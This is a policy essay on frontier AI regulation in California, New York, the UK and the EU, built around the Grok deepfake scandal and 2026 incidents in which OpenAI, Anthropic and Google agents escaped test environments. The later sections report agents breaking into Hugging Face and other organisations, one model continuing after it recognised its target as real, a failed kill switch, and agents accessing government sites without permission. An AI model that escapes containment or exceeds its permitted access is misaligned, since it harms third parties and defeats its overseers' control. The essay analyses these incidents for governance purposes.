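New York has put its frontier AI office inside the state's banking and insurance regulator, which blurs the distinction between sector and horizontal regulation. The office will charge large developers for its costs, and they may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement naming their owners and contacts. This requirement is closer to registration than licensing, because the office does not judge whether a developer is safe. But the arrangement gives New York a budget and the power to make rules, both of which California's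 SB 53 mostly lacks.

California's main advantage is its protection for whistleblowers. Developers may not punish safety employees who report either a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law to a manager with authority to act, the state Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. If a dismissed employee shows in court that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

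In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who the law's new whistleblower protection covers. It applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report that the company has broken a rule. That law is less help if the engineer discovers a danger that breaks no rule, which is quite likely because the AI law contains so few rules.

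### Holding developers to their own plans

Neither state sets a maximum level of risk or lists the tests that a model must pass. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The main legal constraint is that a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or making a materially misleading statement about it.

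A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise less. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons, and another promises to "consider external testing where appropriate". If both then release a model that no outsider has tested, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not.

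SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its promises later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers.

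The case for this approach is much the same as the case for starting with principles. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that governments may entrench bad policy if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Published plans and incident reports give governments evidence for writing better rules.

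That is a sensible aim, but the "verify" half is weak. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer, test a model or send in an auditor. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Brookings observes that much of the law codifies what big companies already claim to do. This still has some value, because a company that could once have quietly dropped a voluntary commitment now has to do so in public.

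The penalties are small compared with the EU's. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter and would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut both maximums by 90%.

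### SB 53's first year

The law's first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's systems. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

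KQED interprets the exception as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording looks narrower, since a test of how well a model can hack is not obviously designed to make the model deceive its developer. But the state would also have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, and its officials evidently did not think the incident qualified. The law was meant to give governments early evidence, but it did not capture this near miss, even though near misses are often the most useful evidence available before a disaster.

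California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 by late 2026, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

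### Federal attempts to override the states

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws under the US Constitution, a rule called pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, with no federal law to replace them. The California Attorney General's office campaigned against the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In December 2025, Trump then issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some of the states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act a few days later, as the National Law Review noted.

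Members of Congress have since tried to combine pre-emption with federal duties. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which neither California nor New York requires. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected to the draft, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

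In September, senators were negotiating a draft that went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. This draft too would override state AI laws. These were among dozens of AI bills before Congress, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), and none had become a general law on frontier AI by early December.

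In the meantime, the federal government relies on cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Like Britain's AISI, the center cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. At the end of September 2026, Trump met the heads of AI companies and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect regulate itself.

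Days later, on 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Clayton will lead the force and that its other members include the FTC chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The force answers to the president and the White House chief of staff. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also names Clayton as a leader, but describes him as heading the force together with the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson.

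The task force could help agencies share what they know, which is close to what NTIA proposed. But its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI as well as to protect Americans' interests, and a president cannot give it powers over developers that Congress has not granted. The FDA would still have authority over the X-ray software but very little over the model it is built on.

### One federal standard or several state laws

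A developer normally sells the same model in every state, so a strict law in California affects people in Texas who had no vote on it. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and weapons scientists who can best judge some of the worst risks. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that regulation would work better at the federal level. Complying with many different state laws could also be expensive. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns of heavy compliance burdens and exposed trade secrets.

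The complaint that state laws conflict is fairly weak for frontier models, because the states have copied one another. A developer that reports every critical incident within 72 hours meets both California's normal deadline and New York's. KPMG (2026) says that Illinois based its mid-2026 law on the other two, with some additional requirements, and that the states could create a "de facto" national standard. California has also accepted some of the argument for uniformity. SB 53 bars the state's cities from making new rules on catastrophic risk, and lets developers satisfy its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved.

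The best argument for state action is that Congress may do nothing. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because of its record of gridlock on data protection and AI. American finance offers a precedent from 2004, when the OCC stopped states from applying many of their predatory lending laws to national banks, although no federal rules of similar strength replaced them.

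Whether pre-emption would make people safer therefore depends on what federal rules come with it. The 2025 ban offered none. A federal law with regular audits and a power to block releases would be stronger than SB 53, if an agency had the staff to enforce it. The scope of pre-emption would also matter. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the House draft, which would bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". If a state required chatbots not to encourage self-harm, and a developer could comply only by retraining its model, the state and the developer could argue for years over whether the law targeted development or use.

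### What falls between the agencies and the states

The United States regulates AI mainly through sector agencies, though a few states have added horizontal laws. These laws apply whatever industry uses the model, and they cover internal use, which the EU treats less clearly. But they address only certain extreme harms. If the general-purpose model used in the X-ray software caused hundreds of deaths by missing tumours, that would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. The FDA could recall the software, but the developer could keep selling the model to other companies.

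State and federal authorities may also fail to share information. California can pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to, and it must strongly consider trade secrets and security before it does. The FDA has no right under SB 53 to see a developer's test results. A state office that learns of a dangerous model can read the developer's summary, warn other authorities and ask the Attorney General to seek a fine if the developer has broken its plan. But SB 53 provides no penalty if the developer has faithfully followed a weak plan.

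## Grok's sexualised images: one system under many regulators

California's and New York's frontier laws cover only extreme harms, but the first big AI scandal of 2026 involved a more ordinary kind. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Grok posted many of the results in public, which made the harm unusually visible. Authorities in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations within weeks, and X soon restricted the tool. But neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a decision on X by early December.

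### The scale of the harm

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that monitors online abuse. According to LexisNexis, it calculated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) also draws on the nonprofit's research and puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

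These figures are estimates, and not all sexualised images are illegal. Ofcom and the Commission have said only that some of the images may be. If one in a hundred was, Grok made about 30,000 illegal images in those few days.

Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

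### Who acted, and under which law

| Date in 2026 | Authority and law | Step | Who or what it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Asked X for an explanation | The platform |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Opened a formal investigation | The platform |
| 14–16 January | California's Attorney General, general state laws | Opened an investigation, then demanded that xAI stop | The chatbot's developer |
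| 26 January | European Commission, Digital Services Act | Opened a formal investigation | The platform, including Grok's features within it |
| 3 February | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), data protection law | Opened an investigation of X and xAI | The platform, the chatbot and its development |
| 6 February | UK criminal law | Made it an offence to create or request such images | The user |
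| 14 October | Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Narrowed its investigation | The platform |
| 2 December | EU AI Act | Began to apply a new ban | AI systems and the organisations using them |

X changed the tool before any regulator ordered it to. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*, X first restricted access to paying subscribers, which limited how many people could abuse the tool but did not stop the abuse. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that by mid-January X had promised that Grok would no longer "undress" real people where this was illegal. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that Ofcom called the changes a "welcome development" on 15 January but kept its investigation open. Later that month, a Commission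 official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission.

In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters for findings that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said that the subjects had not consented. The article does not make clear who ran the tests or when, so it is weak evidence of how Grok behaved by the autumn. Still, it suggests that there was good reason to doubt that the problem was over after X's announcement.

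Ofcom's investigation concerns X's duties as a platform. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and remove such material quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It sent X legally binding requests for information in January. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok during February and March using Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices.

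By October the investigation had led to one clear fix, for a fault that Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom had found that users who had not proved their age could sometimes see pornography on X that was meant to be behind an age check. X corrected this, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making any finding. It continued to examine X's duties on illegal content and complaints, and the case was still open at the start of December, almost eleven months after it began.

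Six days after Ofcom narrowed the case, its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, cited X to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee as a company that had changed its behaviour (*Oral evidence*, 2026). X had made some changes, and in May it had also given Ofcom commitments on hate and terrorist content. It later met its first targets for reviewing reports faster. But better handling of terrorist posts does not show that Grok's safeguards worked.

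California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI, the chatbot's developer, on 14 January. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. The letter was a threat of legal action, not a court order. Bonta could rely on general state laws against unfair business practices and sexual images made without consent. SB 53 was little help because the images are not a "catastrophic risk" as that law defines the term.

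The ICO's investigation reaches furthest back into Grok's development. Ofcom (2026) said in its 3 February update that the ICO would examine how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they had processed personal data lawfully, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful images. Britain relies on existing regulators, but the one with the clearest legal route to investigating the model itself was enforcing data protection law, a horizontal statute.

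Private lawsuits also concern the model. Vergnolle cites unproven allegations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". If xAI did train Grok on such material, part of the wrongdoing took place before Grok produced any images, at a stage that a platform regulator does not oversee.

### The gap in Britain's online safety law

The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that fits none of these categories falls outside the Act. Even when a chatbot is covered, the Act may not apply to everything it produces.

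Suppose a man uses Grok to make an intimate image of a colleague without her consent. X's duties on illegal content apply if Grok posts the image on X, where other people can see it, but not if he uses the standalone Grok service without searching for anything or sharing the image with anyone there. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate xAI over the standalone service's creation of illegal images.

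If the image is pornographic, another part of the Act requires the service to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks under that rule. But age checks don't protect the woman in the image, because her adult colleague could pass one and still make it.

The government knew that chatbots were a problem before the scandal became public. On 3 December 2025, the technology secretary told MPs that the government would look at how to regulate them. The scandal made the problem urgent, and the government then sought powers to bring more chatbots under the Act.

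The new criminal offence addressed part of the problem more quickly. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI, was already illegal. From 6 February it was also illegal to create or request one, so the man in the example would break the law even if nobody else saw the picture. The police still have to find individual users, which is slow when the tool can make thousands of images an hour. The offence also gave Ofcom no new power over the tool's developer.

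The government also planned to ban "nudification" tools, which remove clothing from pictures of people. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*, asks whether such a ban would cover a system like Grok, which has many other uses. A ban that depended on a tool's main purpose would cover small specialist apps but not the general-purpose chatbot that had caused the scandal.

In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. Such measures can limit how many people see an image, but they work only after someone has made it.

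Enforcement was also slow, even where the law clearly applied. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it. A court can grant an interim order before an investigation is complete, but Oliver Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's work on online safety, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom would need about as much evidence for an interim order as for a full one. In *Online Safety Act*, Griffiths (2026) suggested lowering that threshold and considering giving Ofcom a new power to require urgent action from a company itself. With that power, Ofcom might have been able to make X suspend Grok's image editing in the first week of January, while it worked out whether X had broken the law.

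### Why the EU began with platform law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, already gave the Commission direct authority over X. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). In the DSA, "systemic risk" means broad social harms from a platform, such as the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence, which is a wider meaning than in the AI Act.

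The DSA also requires a platform to assess a new feature before launch if the feature could critically change the platform's risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation covers whether X did this for Grok and sent the Commission a report. The platform law therefore contained something close to a pre-release safety check, at least for a chatbot built into a large social network.

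X's published risk assessments suggest that the check had failed. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. Like Basel II, the DSA let companies measure their own risks. A supervisor could have noticed, without seeing secret test results, that the reports omitted a prominent new feature.

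In January 2026 the AI Act offered the Commission much less, because it did not ban these images and the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Euronews (2026) explains that the EU had mainly treated sexual deepfakes as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, with no single law against making them. The Act's transparency rules require developers to mark AI-generated images as artificial, but these rules were not yet in force, and a label would do little to help the person pictured.

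More than ten months later, the Commission had still not decided the DSA case. Vergnolle notes that European regulators face intense pressure from the American government to enforce the law less strictly. Whatever the reason for the delay, having a suitable duty in law did not lead to a quick decision.

On 31 August the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services large enough to need extra safeguards under the DSA, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. The DSA's stricter rules can now cover a chatbot that is not connected to a social network, but they still apply only to very large services.

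### What the EU added to the AI Act

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act contained no ban on these tools. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that member states' governments added one to their negotiating position in March 2026 and that the European Parliament proposed an equivalent. They reached a deal in May, and the ban applied from 2 December.

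*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text, which prohibits systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion, more than twice the maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models.

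Under the ban, a company may not sell a system designed to make such content, or sell any system without reasonable measures to prevent it, and a deployer may not use a system to make it (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The requirement for preventive measures matters most for Grok because it applies even to systems with thousands of harmless uses. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

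The prohibition is specific about what a system must not produce, but companies and regulators still have to decide which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the safeguards must reliably prevent such content, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and companies must correct reported misuse. A developer therefore cannot install a filter and ignore evidence that users are getting around it. The Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines when the ban began, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) gives 8 January 2027 as the closing date.

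Enforcement will probably be easier against a company like xAI than against small, anonymous websites. A day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but a fine based on turnover may do little to deter a site whose owners are hard to find. Even with a direct ban on the tools, the Commission needed the platforms' help. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their platforms, according to Benton (2026), in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*.

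### Did existing regulators cope?

There is a good case that they did, once the public put pressure on them. Ofcom opened an investigation a week after contacting X, and the Commission followed two weeks later. Bonta and the ICO needed no new AI law to act. X restricted Grok within about ten days of Ofcom's first contact, long before a legislature could have passed a new law. Vergnolle asks whether the EU should enforce its existing rules vigorously before adding more, and the missing Grok assessments support enforcing first.

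The regulators took these first steps quickly, but it is impossible to say how much they contributed to X's decision to act, because X also faced public outrage and political criticism. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had ruled on whether X had broken the law, and neither had yet fined it over the images. A less prominent company facing less criticism might have waited for an order.

The opposite view, that governments found each gap only after people had been hurt, is also mostly right, though Britain had noticed its chatbot problem earlier and not fixed it. The EU's horizontal AI law left out these images until after the scandal. The EU could then add the ban to a bill already under negotiation, which probably saved a good deal of time. If the scandal had come a year later, it might have had to start a new amendment.

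A requirement to prevent foreseeable misuse before release would have been more useful in January than another power to investigate afterwards. The DSA had a version of this requirement for features on very large platforms, and the AI Act now has one for AI systems that could make these images. Someone still has to check the safeguards before the harm becomes public. On X, journalists and victims could see Grok's images and complain. The same images made in private chats on the standalone service would have been much harder to notice, and Ofcom had no authority over their creation.

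## AI agents that left their test environments: risks inside the developer

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. This failure was much less visible than Grok's images. The danger arose inside the developers, partly from models that were not on sale, and no sector regulator was responsible for it. The European Commission had more power to respond than British or American authorities, but by early December it had only asked questions, and lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the tests.

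### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Developers test how well a model can hack so that they know what safeguards it needs before release. They usually ask it to break into a simulated network, with some of the model's normal safeguards switched off so that the test measures its full ability. This is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models broke into three organisations during tests that should have had no internet access.

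| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models involved | Mainly a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research prototype |
| First known activity | May inside OpenAI, July at Hugging Face | April |
| How the developer found out | A security alert on 19 July | A review of old test records, begun on 23 July |
| Had the victims noticed? | Yes, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July | No, at least not the two that Anthropic could reach |
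| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |

OpenAI had missed an earlier warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents gaining unauthorised internet access. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed. As at Northern Rock, some of the necessary information already existed, but the people making decisions did not use it.

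The incidents at Anthropic began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that ran some of its tests. The models had internet access, but Anthropic had told them they didn't, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, continued even after identifying its target as real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from this difference because the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

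Other testers had similar trouble. On 18 September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found models going beyond the limits of one of its tests. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August about 19 such events, two of which involved an OpenAI model, while the rest involved another company's.

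### A danger with no product and no sector

When a bank's AI adviser gives bad advice, the customer can complain, and a regulator oversees the bank. The model that attacked Hugging Face was not being used for banking, medicine or broadcasting. It attacked during a test that Hugging Face did not know about, and Hugging Face had not bought the model.

Sector regulators could at most have told victims in their own industries to improve their security, and could not have made the developer explain why the test had an internet connection.

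The tests were themselves a safety measure, which makes them awkward to regulate. The EU requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, and many reformers want outsiders to do more of this work. Both ideas are sensible, but every additional test gives an agent another chance to escape, and Anthropic's incidents happened in an outside firm's environment. A law that requires testing should therefore also require developers, contractors and government testers to contain the agents securely.

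### OpenAI's pause and its new controls

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and introduced faster monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that the new system was supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the training run or test.

On 20 September another research model got out of a restricted training environment, and the mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet the company's safety standard. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*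 (Beaumont, 2026, for the Associated Press) reported that OpenAI had also disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out stricter controls. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

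These are substantial improvements, but the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. In July, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about eight days before OpenAI's security alert. Stopping them faster would have made little difference while nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop, so the monitoring probably matters more. OpenAI also decided for itself when to pause, what to fix and when to resume. It could weaken the controls later, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether they worked as described.

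### What authorities could require

| Authority | Learn of an incident | Demand documents | Inspect the model | Halt a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Developers must report serious incidents | Yes | Yes, if the AI Act covers the model | Disputed for unreleased models |
| UK's AISI | Only if the developer tells it or it runs the test | No | With the developer's agreement | Only its own tests |
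| California | Developers must report a narrow set of incidents | Through an investigation by the Attorney General | No power under SB 53 | No power under SB 53 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Only if the developer tells it | No | With the developer's agreement | No |

After the incidents, Britain proposed new reporting powers in its cyber security bill, California's Attorney General opened an investigation, and the US government settled for a voluntary accord. EU law already required developers to report incidents, but compliance was mixed. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on another incident in May, when its models escaped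 a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI in May, but a report would have given it a reason to ask about containment two months before the Hugging Face attack.

### The Commission's questions

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Later that month the Commission used its powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

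According to the European Commission, its panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the panel that the Commission had asked about security, including whether developers ran models in environments the models could not break out of. It also describes the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

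A formal investigation would be the next step. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could begin that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Under the regulation in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, companies can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings, so a fine would probably take many more months.

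Some of this delay is normal for a fair procedure, but Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission also faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, wrote elsewhere that information requests were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

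Euronews asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes its test environment. The answer depends on how the Act's exemption for pre-release research interacts with its systemic-risk duties, which also apply during development.

The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. On that view, the incidents could show that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The argument has some force, because if the duties began only at release, a developer could ignore dangers in training and testing, and the Act's reference to development would mean little.

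Lawyers who doubt this note that both companies' incidents happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. Using the Act's powers on unreleased models therefore raises "complex interpretive questions". A research model that its developer never sells might never come under the Act's duties.

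The answer may well depend on the model. A developer testing a model that is already on sale in Europe would find it hard to invoke an exemption for work before release. If the developer is preparing the model for sale, the Commission can argue that the duties have already begun. The Commission's position is weakest for models that the developer does not intend to sell, such as Anthropic's prototype and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

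The Commission could also rely on its view that an internal model counts as on the market if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. An agent that took Europeans' data from a company's systems might meet that test, although the test fits deliberate uses better than accidents. This may be one reason the Commission asked whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU.

Winning the argument would not guarantee a useful remedy, because ordering a model off the European market achieves nothing if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told Soares that a developer could say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators specify other measures they could require, such as limits on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems. OpenAI has since adopted a similar measure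 for its frontier training, but a legal requirement would also bind developers that had not had a publicly embarrassing incident.

### How far the incidents favour a horizontal law

Sector regulation was almost no help here, which is a good argument for giving some authority direct power over developers. But the companies acted much faster than any authority did. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after its security alert. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found suspicious records, and published its findings a week later. Bloomberg reported the Commission's plans more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. An opponent of the EU's approach could reasonably say that the law added paperwork when the companies were already fixing the problem.

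However, the voluntary response depended partly on luck. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, and found incidents that had gone unnoticed since April. If Hugging Face's security had been worse, all of this might have come out much later.

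A legal duty to report would not have fixed this by itself, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Occasional inspections would not have fixed it either. Anthropic found the problem in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, so an inspector who checked 1,000 runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing even one. Developers need to monitor every run themselves, and the law can help most by requiring this and having someone check that the monitoring works.

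Enforcement could also discourage openness. Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of its own mistakes and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. If the first large fine under the Act falls on a company that published such an account, others may search their records less thoroughly. The Commission could reduce that risk by punishing poor containment and late reporting, and by lowering fines for companies that disclose promptly. But it cannot excuse a company from all responsibility just for disclosing an incident, because the duty to prevent such incidents would then lose much of its force.

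### Internal use before release

Developers test unreleased models, but their staff also use them for weeks or months, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover this period, even if it covered every sector.

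Internal use can reveal dangers that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model designed for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not detected, so OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting a limited group use it again. The response was careful, but the failures show that passing the earlier tests had not established that the model was safe enough for staff to use.

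Researchers had identified the gap well before the summer of 2026. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) called the governance of internal use a "critical blind spot" and recommended that companies extend their safety policies to cover such use. Before staff used a model, the company would test whether the model might secretly pursue its own aims and whether the company could still control it if it did.

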